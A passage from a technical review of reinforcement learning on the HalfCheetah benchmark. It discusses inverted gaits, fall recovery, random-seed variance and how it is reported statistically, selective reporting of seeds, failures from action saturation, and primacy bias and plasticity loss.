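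Designers can also spare the agent the search by starting some episodes with the robot already down. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, did this with Hopper and Walker2d. They also removed the rule that ended an episode after a fall and added a penalty for having the torso at the wrong height. Both robots learned to get up and then move forward. They did not modify HalfCheetah, and they changed the starting poses and the reward together, so the result does not show which change mattered more.

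More recent work on humanoid robots uses the same idea. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) lets the robot go limp and collapse, then starts a share of episodes from the resulting poses. *ROOF* (2026) starts some episodes with the robot partly or almost standing, so that it can practise the later stages of getting up before it can reach them from the floor. Starting partway up shortens *k* in the earlier example, so ordinary noise can reach the reward. These designs would be unnecessary if random exploration found the whole movement easily.

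### What the policy does at unfamiliar angles

A policy may also fail to recover because it has little experience of the positions between inverted and upright. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that policies trained on the standard tasks worked well only near the states they had visited in training. Their walker moved well from its usual starting pose, but even a small disturbance could make it fall, and it could not get up.

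HalfCheetah copes better with some unfamiliar positions. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained agents from nearly fixed starting poses and then tested them with the leg joints at random angles across their whole range. They used TD3 and another physics simulator, PyBullet, and averaged over ten runs:

| Robot | Usual starting pose | Random joint angles | Random joint angles, after training on them |
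|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,808 | 2,118 | 2,002 |
| Walker2D | 2,459 | 10 | 585 |

The walker failed almost completely, while HalfCheetah kept about three-quarters of its return. Reda and colleagues think HalfCheetah did better because it is naturally stable once it has dropped to the ground, so it quickly settles into similar positions from many different starts. They varied the joint angles but not the pitch of the torso, so the test provides little evidence about a robot on its back. The same stability could make it harder for the robot to get off its back if it settles just as firmly upside down.

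Getting up is also harder because the simulator keeps a running total of the pitch angle, which doesn't reset after a full turn. A robot that went over backward can get up by rolling back to a pitch near 0, where the policy has at least some experience. It can also complete the somersault, but then it lands on its feet at a pitch of about −6.28, a value the policy may never have received.

A neural network can respond badly to such a value. The DDPG networks in *GEP-PG* use rectified linear units, so their output keeps growing or shrinking linearly outside the range of the training data. A final function then maps the result to between −1 and 1. An unusually large angle can therefore drive a motor to full torque in one direction, even if that is the wrong movement at that moment. The robot may land on its feet and immediately flip over again.

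ANYmal's controller had a similar problem. It failed only three times in more than 100 falls, when a joint had turned through 2π or more, because such angles were very rare in training. The paper suggests an easy fix: subtract whole turns from the joint angle before passing it to the policy. This would also work for HalfCheetah's pitch angle, as would giving the policy the angle's sine and cosine, but neither change would teach the agent to get off its back.

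### The gradient cliff, and a second way onto the back

Irpan's account starts with an agent that cannot yet run, but a good runner can also end up on its back. In *GEP-PG*, Cédric Colas, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer say that HalfCheetah suddenly loses return when it runs too fast and falls. They compare this loss to a "gradient cliff", a term they take from earlier work by Joel Lehman and colleagues. They base this on their own experience with the task and do not give a speed at which the drop begins.

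Such a cliff is difficult for a gradient-based algorithm because the gradient gives only the slope at the current policy, and just before the edge that slope still points toward more speed. An update of ordinary size can then carry the policy over. Exploration noise makes this more likely, because a gait that is stable without noise may fail when the algorithm adds random torques. Colas and colleagues suggest that this may be why extra noise seems to do more harm on HalfCheetah than on a simpler task they tested.

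In the earlier example, a robot that runs at 5 points per step and never falls has a value of 500. Suppose it could run at 6 points per step but risked falling, and after a fall it would slide along at 2 points per step for good. Running faster would raise its value only if it fell less than once every 297 steps on average, or about once every 15 seconds. If it could get up quickly, it could fall more often and still benefit from the extra speed.

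A runner that falls over is more likely to get back on its feet than the agent in Irpan's account. It has already learned to run, so in the example a lucky recovery earns 303 instead of 121, and the algorithm reinforces it. It also starts each new episode upright and can run until it next falls, and any replay buffer contains examples of good running. An agent that flipped before it learned to run has none of these advantages. If this reasoning is right, lasting inverted gaits should be more common among agents that first turned over early in training, while agents that learned to run first should be on their backs mostly late in an episode, after a fall.

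## Experiments that change only the random seed

If chance determines whether an agent learns to flip before it learns to run, training runs that differ only in their seed should sometimes end with different gaits. Several groups have trained HalfCheetah agents this way since 2017, but they compared returns, which do not show how the robot moves.

### Ten TRPO runs in two groups of five

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) asked in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* whether a researcher could make an algorithm look better or worse just by changing the seeds. This was a practical concern because some public reinforcement learning code included a routine that searches for the best seed.

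In "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters", Henderson et al. tuned TRPO and DDPG on HalfCheetah-v1 and Hopper-v1, then trained ten agents with different seeds. They randomly split the ten runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' average learning curves. With TRPO on HalfCheetah, the two curves were clearly separated, and a t-test gave t = −9.0916 and p = 0.0016. On Hopper, the test gave t = 2.2243 and p = 0.1825, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. They give no test values for DDPG but describe its results as unstable on both tasks even after tuning.

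The Hopper result does not mean that the seed matters less there, because returns varied more on Hopper than on HalfCheetah, which makes a gap between two groups harder to detect. After 5,000 training iterations, TRPO had an average return of 2,421 on Hopper, with a standard deviation of 797, and 5,011 on HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 444.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports the same t and p for ten TRPO runs on HalfCheetah. This paper is much better known and is the usual source for the claim that seeds alone can produce "statistically different" results. Riashat Islam and Peter Henderson worked on both papers, and the values agree to the fourth decimal place, so the papers almost certainly describe one experiment and should not count as two independent findings.

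### What the t-test can support

A two-sample t-test compares the gap between two averages with the scatter inside each group. For two groups of five runs,

t = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / √(s_A²/5 + s_B²/5)

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations within the groups. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, relative to the scatter, if both groups came from the same population.

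Islam and Henderson averaged the test's results over the whole training curve instead of applying the test once to the final returns, which is why their t-value and p-value do not match. A single test with five runs in each group and t = −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002, roughly eighty times smaller than the 0.0016 they report. An average of many p-values is not itself a p-value, so 0.0016 cannot be interpreted as one.

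Islam and colleagues say that they split the ten runs into two groups of five at random, but not how many times they did so. There are 126 possible splits, and since only chance separates the groups, about one in twenty should give a p-value below 0.05. If the researchers drew a single split, they happened on a rare one, but if they tried several and showed the most striking, the p-value makes the difference look more surprising than it is. One example is enough for their stated aim, which was to find out whether such a misleading comparison is possible, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

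If both groups have the same scatter, t = −9.09 means that their averages are nearly six standard deviations apart. Splitting ten values from one bell curve into the best five and the worst five typically gives a t of only about 4 in magnitude. Taken at face value, then, the ten runs fell into two clusters. The clusters could reflect two gaits or just fast and slow upright running, and the averaging over the curve may have inflated t. Neither paper describes how these ten agents moved.

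Henderson and colleagues themselves write that their statistical tests "may not be the best fit for comparing RL algorithms" and call for more work on the question. *GEP-PG* criticizes them for still using five seeds in the rest of their experiments after showing that averages over five seeds can mislead.

Five DDPG runs on HalfCheetah had a mean return of 5,037, with a 95% confidence interval of 3,664 to 6,574. For PPO, the mean was 3,043 and the interval was 1,920 to 4,165. Each interval is more than 2,000 points wide, the equivalent of over 100 metres of travel.

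The choice of implementation affected returns more than the seed did. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO five times each, with the same default network. The mean returns on HalfCheetah were 1,939, 834 and 205. A difference between TRPO agents from two papers may therefore come from the code, so isolating the effect of the seed requires runs of the same code.

### Forty runs of DDPG

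*GEP-PG* tested whether 20 seeds would be enough for a reliable baseline against which to compare its own exploration method. The researchers trained ordinary DDPG 40 times on HalfCheetah and 40 times on Continuous Mountain Car, a simple task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They then drew two groups of 20 runs at random, tested whether the groups differed, and repeated this 1,000 times.

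They used two tests, a t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the observed returns thousands of times to estimate a range for the true difference. They also scored each run in two ways. The *final metric* averages the last 100 test episodes of training, and the *absolute metric* averages 100 episodes of the best policy the run produced.

| Task | Test | Absolute metric | Final metric |
|---|---|---|---|
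| HalfCheetah | t-test | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HalfCheetah | Bootstrap | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Continuous Mountain Car | t-test | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Continuous Mountain Car | Bootstrap | 0.0% | 5.1% |

The percentages are the share of draws in which the groups differed significantly. This never happened on HalfCheetah, and the researchers concluded that 20 seeds are enough to counter the variance.

The 5.1% is about what would be expected by chance, since a test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in about 5% of draws from a single population. The zeros are surprising, because 1,000 draws should have produced around 50 false alarms for each test. One possible explanation is that a run could belong to both groups in a draw, which would make the groups more alike than two separate experiments would be, but it isn't clear from the description whether this could happen.

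Larger groups make the averages more precise, but the rate of false alarms stays near 5% for a sound test, whether each group has five runs or 20. In the main experiments of *GEP-PG*, 20 runs of the same DDPG baseline had a mean final return of 3,596 and a standard deviation of 1,102. With that much variation, the averages of two groups of five would differ by 700 points or more about a third of the time, even though only the seed had changed. The averages of two groups of 20 would differ by 350 points or more about as often.

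A run one standard deviation below the mean would score about 2,500 and a run one above it about 4,700, a difference of around 110 metres per episode. In some of the slow runs, the agent may have moved on its back, as Plappert and colleagues saw when using the same algorithm with action noise, but the scores are not enough to confirm this.

### A hundred seeds of random search

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, introduced augmented random search (ARS), the method used in the Dojo example that moved backward. They could do many more runs than the other groups because ARS takes little compute. Its policy is linear, meaning that each torque command is a weighted sum of the observations, with no neural network. For HalfCheetah, which has 17 observations and six torques, the policy has 102 weights.

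ARS explores by changing the policy's weights. In each iteration, it draws several random changes and runs one episode with each change added to the weights and one with it subtracted. It then moves the weights toward the version of each pair that scored better, in proportion to the difference in reward.

Mania, Guy and Recht chose settings using three seeds, then drew 100 new seeds and trained ARS on six tasks with each. ARS found a good policy for at least about 70% of the seeds on every task except Walker2d, where it did so for only 20%. The seed made the least difference on HalfCheetah.

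This seems to contradict the TRPO result, in which HalfCheetah was the task where two groups of runs differed significantly. But Mania and colleagues measured how widely the returns of 100 runs spread, while a t-test can find a significant difference between groups even when all their returns are fairly close together. The algorithms and policies also differ, and a linear policy may fail in fewer ways on this body. Sensitivity to the seed therefore depends on both the algorithm and the task, so saying only that HalfCheetah is sensitive to the seed is too broad. Testing on HalfCheetah can also make an algorithm look more robust than it is. Mania and colleagues point out that the researchers who introduced SAC examined its sensitivity to seeds only on this task.

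The most useful result on gaits comes from another robot, Humanoid, a simulated person that can move in three dimensions. Mania and colleagues found many different gaits among its agents, including hopping on one leg, walking backward and swirling. These unusual gaits appeared with the seeds where training was slower. Mania and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 agents used each gait.

ARS starts with every weight at zero, so all 100 agents began with the same policy, which outputs no torque. Different initial networks therefore cannot explain why one Humanoid hopped and another swirled. The seed could affect only the random changes that ARS tried and the random elements of the simulation, such as the starting state. This is direct evidence that chance during training can determine which gait an agent learns, although it comes from Humanoid, not HalfCheetah.

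Mania and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a low return. With some seeds, ARS needed more iterations but eventually found a policy with a high reward, while with others it settled on locally optimal behaviour. A single score taken partway through training is not enough to tell which of these is happening.

### Choosing the best five of thirty

Running many seeds and reporting only the best ones makes an algorithm look stronger and more consistent than it is. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues demonstrated this on HalfCheetah in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) while trying to reproduce published SAC results.

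The original 2018 paper on SAC, by Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues, compared it with DDPG and other algorithms using five runs each. Patterson and colleagues trained SAC and DDPG with 30 seeds each. When they followed the original paper's description, SAC's mean return was lower than the published value, and its returns varied more between runs than the published ones. They then added a period of random actions at the start of training, which was in the original code but not mentioned in the paper. This brought the mean close to the published value, but the returns still varied more between runs.

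Finally, Patterson and colleagues kept only the best five of the 30 seeds for each algorithm. This brought SAC's mean and spread closer to the published figures. They call this selection bad practice and say they did it only to reproduce the published results.

The shaded bands in these plots extend from the worst run to the best, so they tend to widen as runs are added. Five draws from a bell curve span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, and 30 draws span about 4.1. The band for 30 runs should therefore be about three-quarters wider than the band for five, even if the experiments were otherwise identical. Patterson and colleagues mention the larger number of seeds as a possible explanation, and the wider band does not show that Haarnoja and colleagues picked favorable seeds.

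By the same arithmetic, the best five of 30 draws average about 1.4 standard deviations above the true mean and span only about one standard deviation. If returns varied across seeds as much as they did for the DDPG baseline in *GEP-PG*, reporting only the best five would add roughly 1,600 points to the reported return. If agents that move on their backs score badly, this selection would also remove them from the published record.

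### Collapsed and excluded runs in newer work

Experiments with 2017 versions of TRPO and DDPG are now mostly of historical interest. Newer work on HalfCheetah often uses SAC or algorithms built on it, but training can still fail with individual seeds.

In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified HalfCheetah-v5 so that the agent has two ways to push. One affects the motors only at the current step, and the other leaves a torque that fades over later steps. Their method, MINT, is built on SAC and learns which kind of push to use. They compared it with ordinary SAC on the modified task, using five seeds and 200,000 training steps.

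Four of the five MINT runs had returns between 2,146 and 2,196, and the fifth had a return of −398.9. The mean over all five was 1,650, which was not close to any single run's return, and the standard deviation was 1,146. Ordinary SAC had a mean of 1,676.

The comparison depends on whether that one run is included. With all five runs, MINT is behind by 25 points, with an uncertainty of about 1,500 points either way, so the two methods are level. Without the collapsed run, MINT is ahead by 487 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 300 to 674. Mguni and colleagues keep the run in their main table and leave it out of one panel of a figure, and they say so in both places, so readers can see both results.

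They also looked into the failure and found that the failed agent used the lasting kind of push for 99.8% of its actions, while the other four used it for less than 1%. This shows a difference in control but doesn't establish the robot's posture. The robot may have been on its back, thrashing on the spot or moving the wrong way. A negative return is evidence against a successful inverted gait, which would have earned positive reward.

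Researchers can also have good reasons to exclude a run. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) trained HalfCheetah agents with 11 seeds of SAC and 10 of PPO, then stopped the learning and disturbed the agents, for instance by changing gravity or adding noise to their observations. They tested whether a measure of how well observations and actions predict what happens next could be used to detect a disturbance sooner than the reward could. They needed steady behaviour before the disturbance to set an alarm threshold, so they excluded seeds with an unstable baseline from the detection rates.

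That rule suits their question, but it would bias a survey of gaits. An agent that runs, falls, slides for a while and gets up again is likely to have an unsteady baseline, so the rule would probably exclude one of the behaviours the survey is meant to count.

### What a return leaves out

Henderson and colleagues describe an agent that earned a respectable return without ever learning the intended movement. In the Swimmer task, a chain of jointed segments has to propel itself through a fluid, but an agent can reach a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The learning curve rises as it would for a successful agent, so the failure is visible only on video.

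In their own benchmark, a return of 130 on Swimmer would have beaten the averages of three of the four algorithms. PPO averaged 107, ACKTR (a relative of TRPO) 50 and DDPG 31, while TRPO averaged 214. In one comparison, Mania and colleagues count the training steps until an agent reaches 128.25 on Swimmer, a threshold they took from earlier work and one that an agent could reach by curling up and flailing.

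The standard Humanoid task has a similar problem. It gives 5 points for every step on which the robot has not fallen, so a robot that stands still for a whole episode scores nearly 5,000. Mania and colleagues found that ARS learned to stand still on tasks with such a bonus, and they removed the bonus during training. They also rejected an earlier success threshold of 2,500 as meaningless for locomotion, since a robot can pass it without taking a step.

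HalfCheetah has no bonus for survival, but a middling return is still ambiguous. A return of 1,500 could come from a slow runner, a robot sliding on its back, or an agent that ran well for 15 seconds at 5 points per step, then fell and got stuck.

An agent's return is therefore not evidence of whether its gait is upright or inverted. Henderson and colleagues recommend showing "demonstrations of the learned policy in action" along with returns, and they published videos of their own agents.

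The seed experiments on HalfCheetah mostly lack this information:

| Study | Algorithm and number of runs | Main result | Movement described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues; Henderson and colleagues | TRPO, 10 | Two groups of five differed, t = −9.09 | None for HalfCheetah |
| *GEP-PG* | DDPG, 40 | Two groups of 20 never differed in 1,000 draws | Falls at high speed, without a count |
| Mania and colleagues | ARS, 100 | Least seed-sensitive of six tasks | Unusual gaits on Humanoid only |
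| Patterson and colleagues | SAC and DDPG, 30 each | Best five seeds came closer to published scores | None |
| Mguni and colleagues | MINT, 5 | One run at −399, four near 2,160 | Type of push, not posture |
| Hafez and colleagues | SAC, 11; PPO, 10 | Unstable seeds left out of detection rates | None |

None of these accounts reports how many HalfCheetah runs ended upside down. They show that the seed can change how much reward an agent gets and, for Humanoid, which gait it learns. It is plausible that the seed also determines whether HalfCheetah runs on its feet or its back, but these experiments did not test that.

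### Why an average can describe no agent at all

When runs settle into different gaits, even a correct average can mislead. Suppose that a laboratory trains ten agents. Seven run upright and earn 5,000 each, and three slide on their backs and earn 2,000 each. The mean is

(7 × 5,000 + 3 × 2,000) / 10 = 4,100

No agent scored within 900 points of the average, 4,100. A reader given only that average would picture a robot that runs at a little over 4 metres per second, which none of the agents does. The average learning curve would also hide the differences between seeds, because it would rise smoothly and level off at 4,100.

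Also reporting the standard deviation does not solve the problem. Suppose a second laboratory trains ten agents that all run upright but at different speeds, with returns spaced evenly from 1,940 to 6,260.

| | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on their backs | 3 | 0 |
| Mean return | 4,100 | 4,100 |
| Standard deviation | About 1,450 | About 1,450 |
| Median return | 5,000 | 4,100 |

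A paper that reported only the mean and standard deviation would describe both sets of agents the same way. The median differs between the sets, but readers still couldn't tell from it that three agents were inverted, because it comes from an upright agent.

Two gait modes can also make the averages of small groups differ. If the first laboratory split its ten runs at random into two groups of five, all three inverted agents would be in the same group one time in six. The group averages would then be 3,200 and 5,000. In every other split they would be 3,800 and 4,400. Someone who saw only the averages might attribute the larger gap to a general instability of the algorithm, even though each agent had one of two quite repeatable results.

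Patterson and colleagues found a real distribution of this kind on another task. They trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each available action. The mean return was about −425, but most agents scored around −450 and a smaller group scored around −250, so the mean described neither group well.

Rare results are even easier to miss. On PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, about 5% of their DQN runs scored very badly. An experiment with ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these, and would then overestimate the average and underestimate the variation. Some researchers use the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of runs by score, but Patterson and colleagues warn that this can hide an algorithm's failures. If the HalfCheetah agents that ended on their backs had the lowest scores and made up less than a quarter of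 the runs, the interquartile mean would exclude them all.

They suggest reporting a *tolerance interval*, which estimates the range that contains a given share of all runs, such as 90%. The width of a confidence interval around the mean shrinks toward zero as runs are added, whereas a tolerance interval continues to reflect the spread between runs. For two gait modes, a plot with one dot per run would be better because it would show the gap between them.

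Even that plot could only suggest that two gaits exist. If the inverted agents also earned 5,000, their dots would be mixed in with the others. To count them, someone has to watch the agents or log the pitch angle, which takes little work compared with the training. An episode lasts 50 seconds, so watching one video per run would take 25 minutes for 30 runs and less than an hour and a half for 100. A script that averages the cosine of the pitch angle could sort the runs provisionally in seconds.

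## Experiments that change early training

A new seed changes the initial weights, the first movements and all the later noise at once, so comparing seeds cannot show which of these made two runs differ. Irpan attributes the difference to early exploration. To test that idea, researchers have to change early training deliberately and see how the results change.

The results of two such experiments seem to conflict. In one, HalfCheetah agents that started with more varied data ended with higher returns that differed less from run to run. In the other, which used different robots, pairs of agents with the same start ended up no more alike than pairs with different starts.

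### Filling the replay buffer with varied movements

*GEP-PG* splits training into two phases. The first is a *goal exploration process* (GEP), which collects as many different movements as it can and ignores the reward. On HalfCheetah, it works like this:

1. Draw 50 simple policies at random and run each for one episode.
2. Describe each episode by two numbers, the robot's mean velocity and the lowest position of its head, and store them with the policy.
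3. Pick a random goal, which is a pair of target values for those two numbers.
4. Find the stored policy that came closest to the goal, change its weights slightly at random and run the new policy for one episode.
5. Store the result even if it missed the goal, then pick another goal, until 450 goals have had their turn.

DDPG then starts with an untrained network and a replay buffer that holds these 500 episodes, or half a million steps. It does not inherit the exploring policies, so the return drops at the switch before it climbs again.

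Searching for many different head positions as goals probably makes the robot fall in many ways, since its head can be low when it is on its belly, nose or back. DDPG would then begin with examples of both upright and fallen movement, and the reward each earned.

Colas and colleagues trained 20 agents with each method, for two million steps. The table gives their final returns:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
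|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, action noise | 3,596 | 1,102 | 31% |
| DDPG, parameter noise | 4,961 | 1,288 | 26% |
| GEP, then DDPG with action noise | 4,521 | 738 | 16% |
| GEP, then DDPG with parameter noise | 5,740 | 573 | 10% |
| GEP alone | 2,105 | 881 | 42% |

The exploration phase raised the mean return by 924 points with action noise (95% confidence interval 334 to 1,503) and by 780 with parameter noise (143 to 1,378). It also reduced the standard deviation between runs, by more than half with parameter noise and by a third with action noise. On a standard test for unequal variances, which assumes normally distributed returns, a difference as large as the one with parameter noise would occur by chance roughly once in a thousand experiments. The evidence for a reduction with action noise is much weaker, since chance would produce a difference that large about one time in eleven.

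The agents still scored higher after the exploration data had left the replay buffer. The buffer holds only the latest million steps, so for at least the last half million steps of training it contained nothing from the exploration phase, and the agents learned only from their own experience.

Final returns were higher when the exploration phase had produced more diverse movements and when its best policy had scored well. Changing the number of exploratory episodes between 100 and 2,000 made no difference. As a check, Colas and colleagues filled the buffer with 500 episodes from random policies or from an untrained DDPG agent with parameter noise. This also seemed to reduce the variation between runs, although GEP still gave the highest returns. Some of the benefit may therefore come from collecting varied movements before the first update, without any search for goals.

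Adding more noise at the start did not have the same effect. Colas and colleagues tried action noise that started at twice the usual size and shrank to zero by the end of training. The mean return was 534 points lower than with constant noise, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

These results show that early data can change how well HalfCheetah agents end up running and how much that varies between runs. They do not show that chance differences in ordinary early exploration explain why some runs turn out better than others, because the exploration phase changed the data for every run. The paper also does not report how many agents ended up in each posture, so fewer agents may have ended on their backs, or the same upright gaits may have become faster and more consistent.

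### Pairs of runs with the same start

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested the role of luck more directly. They used DrQ-v2, a relative of DDPG that learns from camera images instead of joint angles and speeds. They chose five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of MuJoCo tasks in which an episode scores at most 1,000. The five, picked because results varied a lot relative to the mean, were a walker, a hopper, a reaching arm, a double pendulum and a finger that turns an object.

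In the first experiment, 40 agents trained on each task for 1,000 episodes. On the walker task, most of the variation in scores came from a few failed runs. Several agents had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of those did not improve in the next 500 either. Apart from the failed runs, the walkers' scores were fairly similar.

Since the failed runs fell behind early, the initial weights and the first random movements were natural suspects. To test them, Bjorck and colleagues created ten starts for each task and trained two agents from each. The two agents in a pair had the same initial weights and the same initial experience, but different random numbers from then on. If a score is the sum of an effect of the start and an independent effect of everything later, then

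correlation between paired scores = variance due to the start / total variance

The correlation was close to zero on all five tasks. By this measure, the start explained almost none of the variation.

With only ten pairs on a single task, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.6. Five results near zero make a strong effect unlikely but don't rule out a modest one.

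The test also covers only a short part of early training. The agents in a pair shared 4,000 frames of random actions, which is four episodes out of 1,000, and then explored independently. The result is evidence against lucky initial weights and a lucky first few episodes, but not against luck in episodes 5 to 50, for example, when a HalfCheetah agent could still be developing the habit of flipping.

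Bjorck and colleagues ruled out two other causes. To test whether the tasks might reward only very precise behaviour, which an agent would have to find by luck, they replaced a growing share of a trained policy's actions with random ones. The score fell gradually instead of collapsing. To test whether poor image processing was the cause, they gave new agents the image-processing layers of an agent that had already learned the task. The average standard deviation fell only from 181 to 174.

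### Motors stuck at their limits

The failed walkers had a numerical problem called *saturation*. The policy network's last step is the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When its output is *a*, its slope is 1 − a², which is 0.75 at an output of 0.5, but only 0.02 at 0.99 and 0.002 at 0.999. The learning rule multiplies each change to the policy by this slope, so a network whose outputs are close to −1 or 1 barely learns.

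In the walker runs that Bjorck and colleagues examined, the average size of the commands was close to 1 early in training. It later fell for most agents but stayed close to 1 for those that failed. The failed agents continued to explore, because the algorithm adds noise after the tanh step, and they received some reward, but they could hardly learn from either.

Irpan's spinning Reacher arm also pushed its joints to their limits, which he traced to its initial weights. In the walker task, the initial weights do not seem to determine which agents escape, since agents that started with the same weights had unrelated results.

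Bjorck and colleagues then tried to prevent saturation. The most effective fix was to rescale the outputs of the last hidden layer so that, taken together as a vector, they always have length one. This stops them from growing and driving the commands to the limits. The table gives averages over the five tasks, and the standard deviation for the walker alone:

| Change | Mean score | Average standard deviation | Standard deviation, walker |
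|---|---|---|---|
| None | 404.8 | 181.0 | 350.1 |
| Smaller initial weights in the final layers | 278.5 | 199.3 | 444.0 |
| Penalty on large outputs before tanh | 468.4 | 100.3 | 15.4 |
| Rescaling in the policy network | 477.9 | 84.1 | 8.0 |
| Rescaling in the policy and value networks | 568.2 | 92.3 | 7.0 |

Changing the initial weights made the results worse, but changing how the network works throughout training almost eliminated the failed walkers. A combined version, tested with 40 seeds, reduced the average standard deviation from 181.0 to 81.8 and raised the mean to 594.0. With further changes for tasks with sparse rewards, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks was less than a third of the original.

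Bjorck and colleagues included DeepMind's cheetah task among their 21 tasks but not among the five they studied closely. Its scores varied little before the fixes, with a standard deviation of 52 on a mean of 710, or about 7%, compared with 48% for the walker. The cheetah agents did worse with the combined fixes, although a higher learning rate improved their scores. Saturation is thus a good explanation for failed walkers, but there is no evidence that it produces inverted cheetahs.

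### Learning too much from the first data

An agent can also learn badly from adequate early data. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines *primacy bias* as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. A network overfits when it matches particular examples so closely that it performs poorly on new ones.

An experiment called heavy priming demonstrated this effect in an extreme case. A SAC agent for a four-legged running task collected 100 steps of experience, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. After that it trained normally, with one update per step, but it still had not recovered nearly a million steps later.

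In another experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC on the same task with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to an agent with fresh networks and the same settings, which learned quickly. The first agent had therefore collected usable data but could not learn from it.

This suggested a remedy. Every 200,000 steps, Nikishin and colleagues gave the SAC agent's networks new random weights but kept the replay buffer. For agents that learn from images, they reset only the last few layers. The benefit depended on how many updates the agent made per step. These SAC scores are interquartile means over ten tasks, including the cheetah:

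| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, the usual setting for SAC, resets appeared to lower the score, though the confidence intervals overlap. The DDPG agents in *GEP-PG* made only half an update per step, so primacy bias does not obviously explain the differences between them.

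The cheetah task also shows little sign of primacy bias. Even with 32 updates per step, agents without resets succeeded consistently, and resets brought no major benefit. The score dropped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps.

In a test with an image-based agent, Nikishin and colleagues reset the layers to their initial weights. This worked almost as well as drawing new random weights, which agrees with Bjorck and colleagues' finding that unlucky initial weights are not the problem. But when they emptied the replay buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

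Resets could help show what keeps a HalfCheetah agent on its back. A reset erases the flipping behavior the policy has learned but leaves the data from it in the replay buffer. If agents returned to the inverted gait after an ordinary reset, but not after one that also emptied the buffer, the stored data would be preserving the gait. If they learned to run upright after either kind of reset, the old weights would be the more likely cause. Nikishin and colleagues did not test this, and their cheetah agents were already succeeding.

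### Later doubts about primacy bias

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming experiment on a task in which a finger spins an object. Their agents collected 1,000 steps of data and then performed up to 100,000 updates. Agents with more priming took longer to learn, but many eventually learned. This test was milder than the original, with ten times as much data and a simpler task, so it does not contradict the original result.

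Hussing and colleagues mainly object to the explanation that SAC's value network, which estimates future reward, had merely overfitted its early data. If it had, its estimates for those data should have been accurate, but they became enormous. Hussing and colleagues attribute this to overestimated values for actions the agent had never tried, which the optimiser then amplified. When they rescaled the value network's features to length one, much as Bjorck and colleagues had done, agents began to learn immediately even after 100,000 priming updates. In ordinary training on a humanoid task with 32 updates per step, the estimates also exploded at arbitrary times, not only at the beginning.

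Researchers now usually study primacy bias as part of *plasticity loss*, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recent work has moved away from early overfitting toward measurable causes, such as inactive neurons and growing weights. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause is still unknown.

Early training still seems to be a vulnerable period. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions of SAC agents on three tasks, with five seeds per setting. On the two harder tasks, a four-legged runner and a walking humanoid, the value network lost plasticity mostly early in training, and noise made this worse. Resets improved scores on these tasks but not on a simpler two-legged runner. The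 most drastic failures came from exploding value estimates, as in Hussing and colleagues' experiments.

*The Courage to Stop* (2025) changes the data instead of the network by ending unpromising episodes early, so that fewer useless steps enter the replay buffer. It reports that this helped preserve plasticity on a humanoid walking task. Ending episodes early could matter more for HalfCheetah, whose episodes normally continue after a fall.

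In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026), 20 SAC agents trained for a million steps in each of three versions of HalfCheetah in turn, labelled "Earth-Standard", "Heavy-Rough" and "Mars-Slippery". Their average return fell at each change and then climbed again, ending the three phases at 8,635, 7,544 and 9,405. Earlier training did not prevent the average agent from learning in the later versions, though fresh agents might have done even better there.

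### A failed run is not an inverted gait

The experiments on early data conflict less than they seem to. Colas and colleagues changed the kind of data that every agent received in its first 500 episodes. Bjorck and colleagues kept the kind of data the same and varied only the random sample of it that each agent received in its first four episodes. If ordinary agents all begin with a similar mixture of twitches and falls, the small differences in their early data cannot explain why their results differ, but giving every agent better data could still help them all considerably.

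A failed walker has almost stopped learning, whereas an agent that wiggles forward on its back has learned a movement that earns reward and may still be learning to slide faster. Preventing saturation would not necessarily lead it to get up.

The little evidence about gaits suggests that the first few episodes do not determine an agent's final gait. Mania and colleagues' Humanoid agents learned different gaits from identical initial weights. Plappert and colleagues' HalfCheetah agents eventually stopped wiggling on their backs when trained with parameter noise, but not with action noise. This suggests that early luck can have a lasting effect when later exploration is too weak to undo it.

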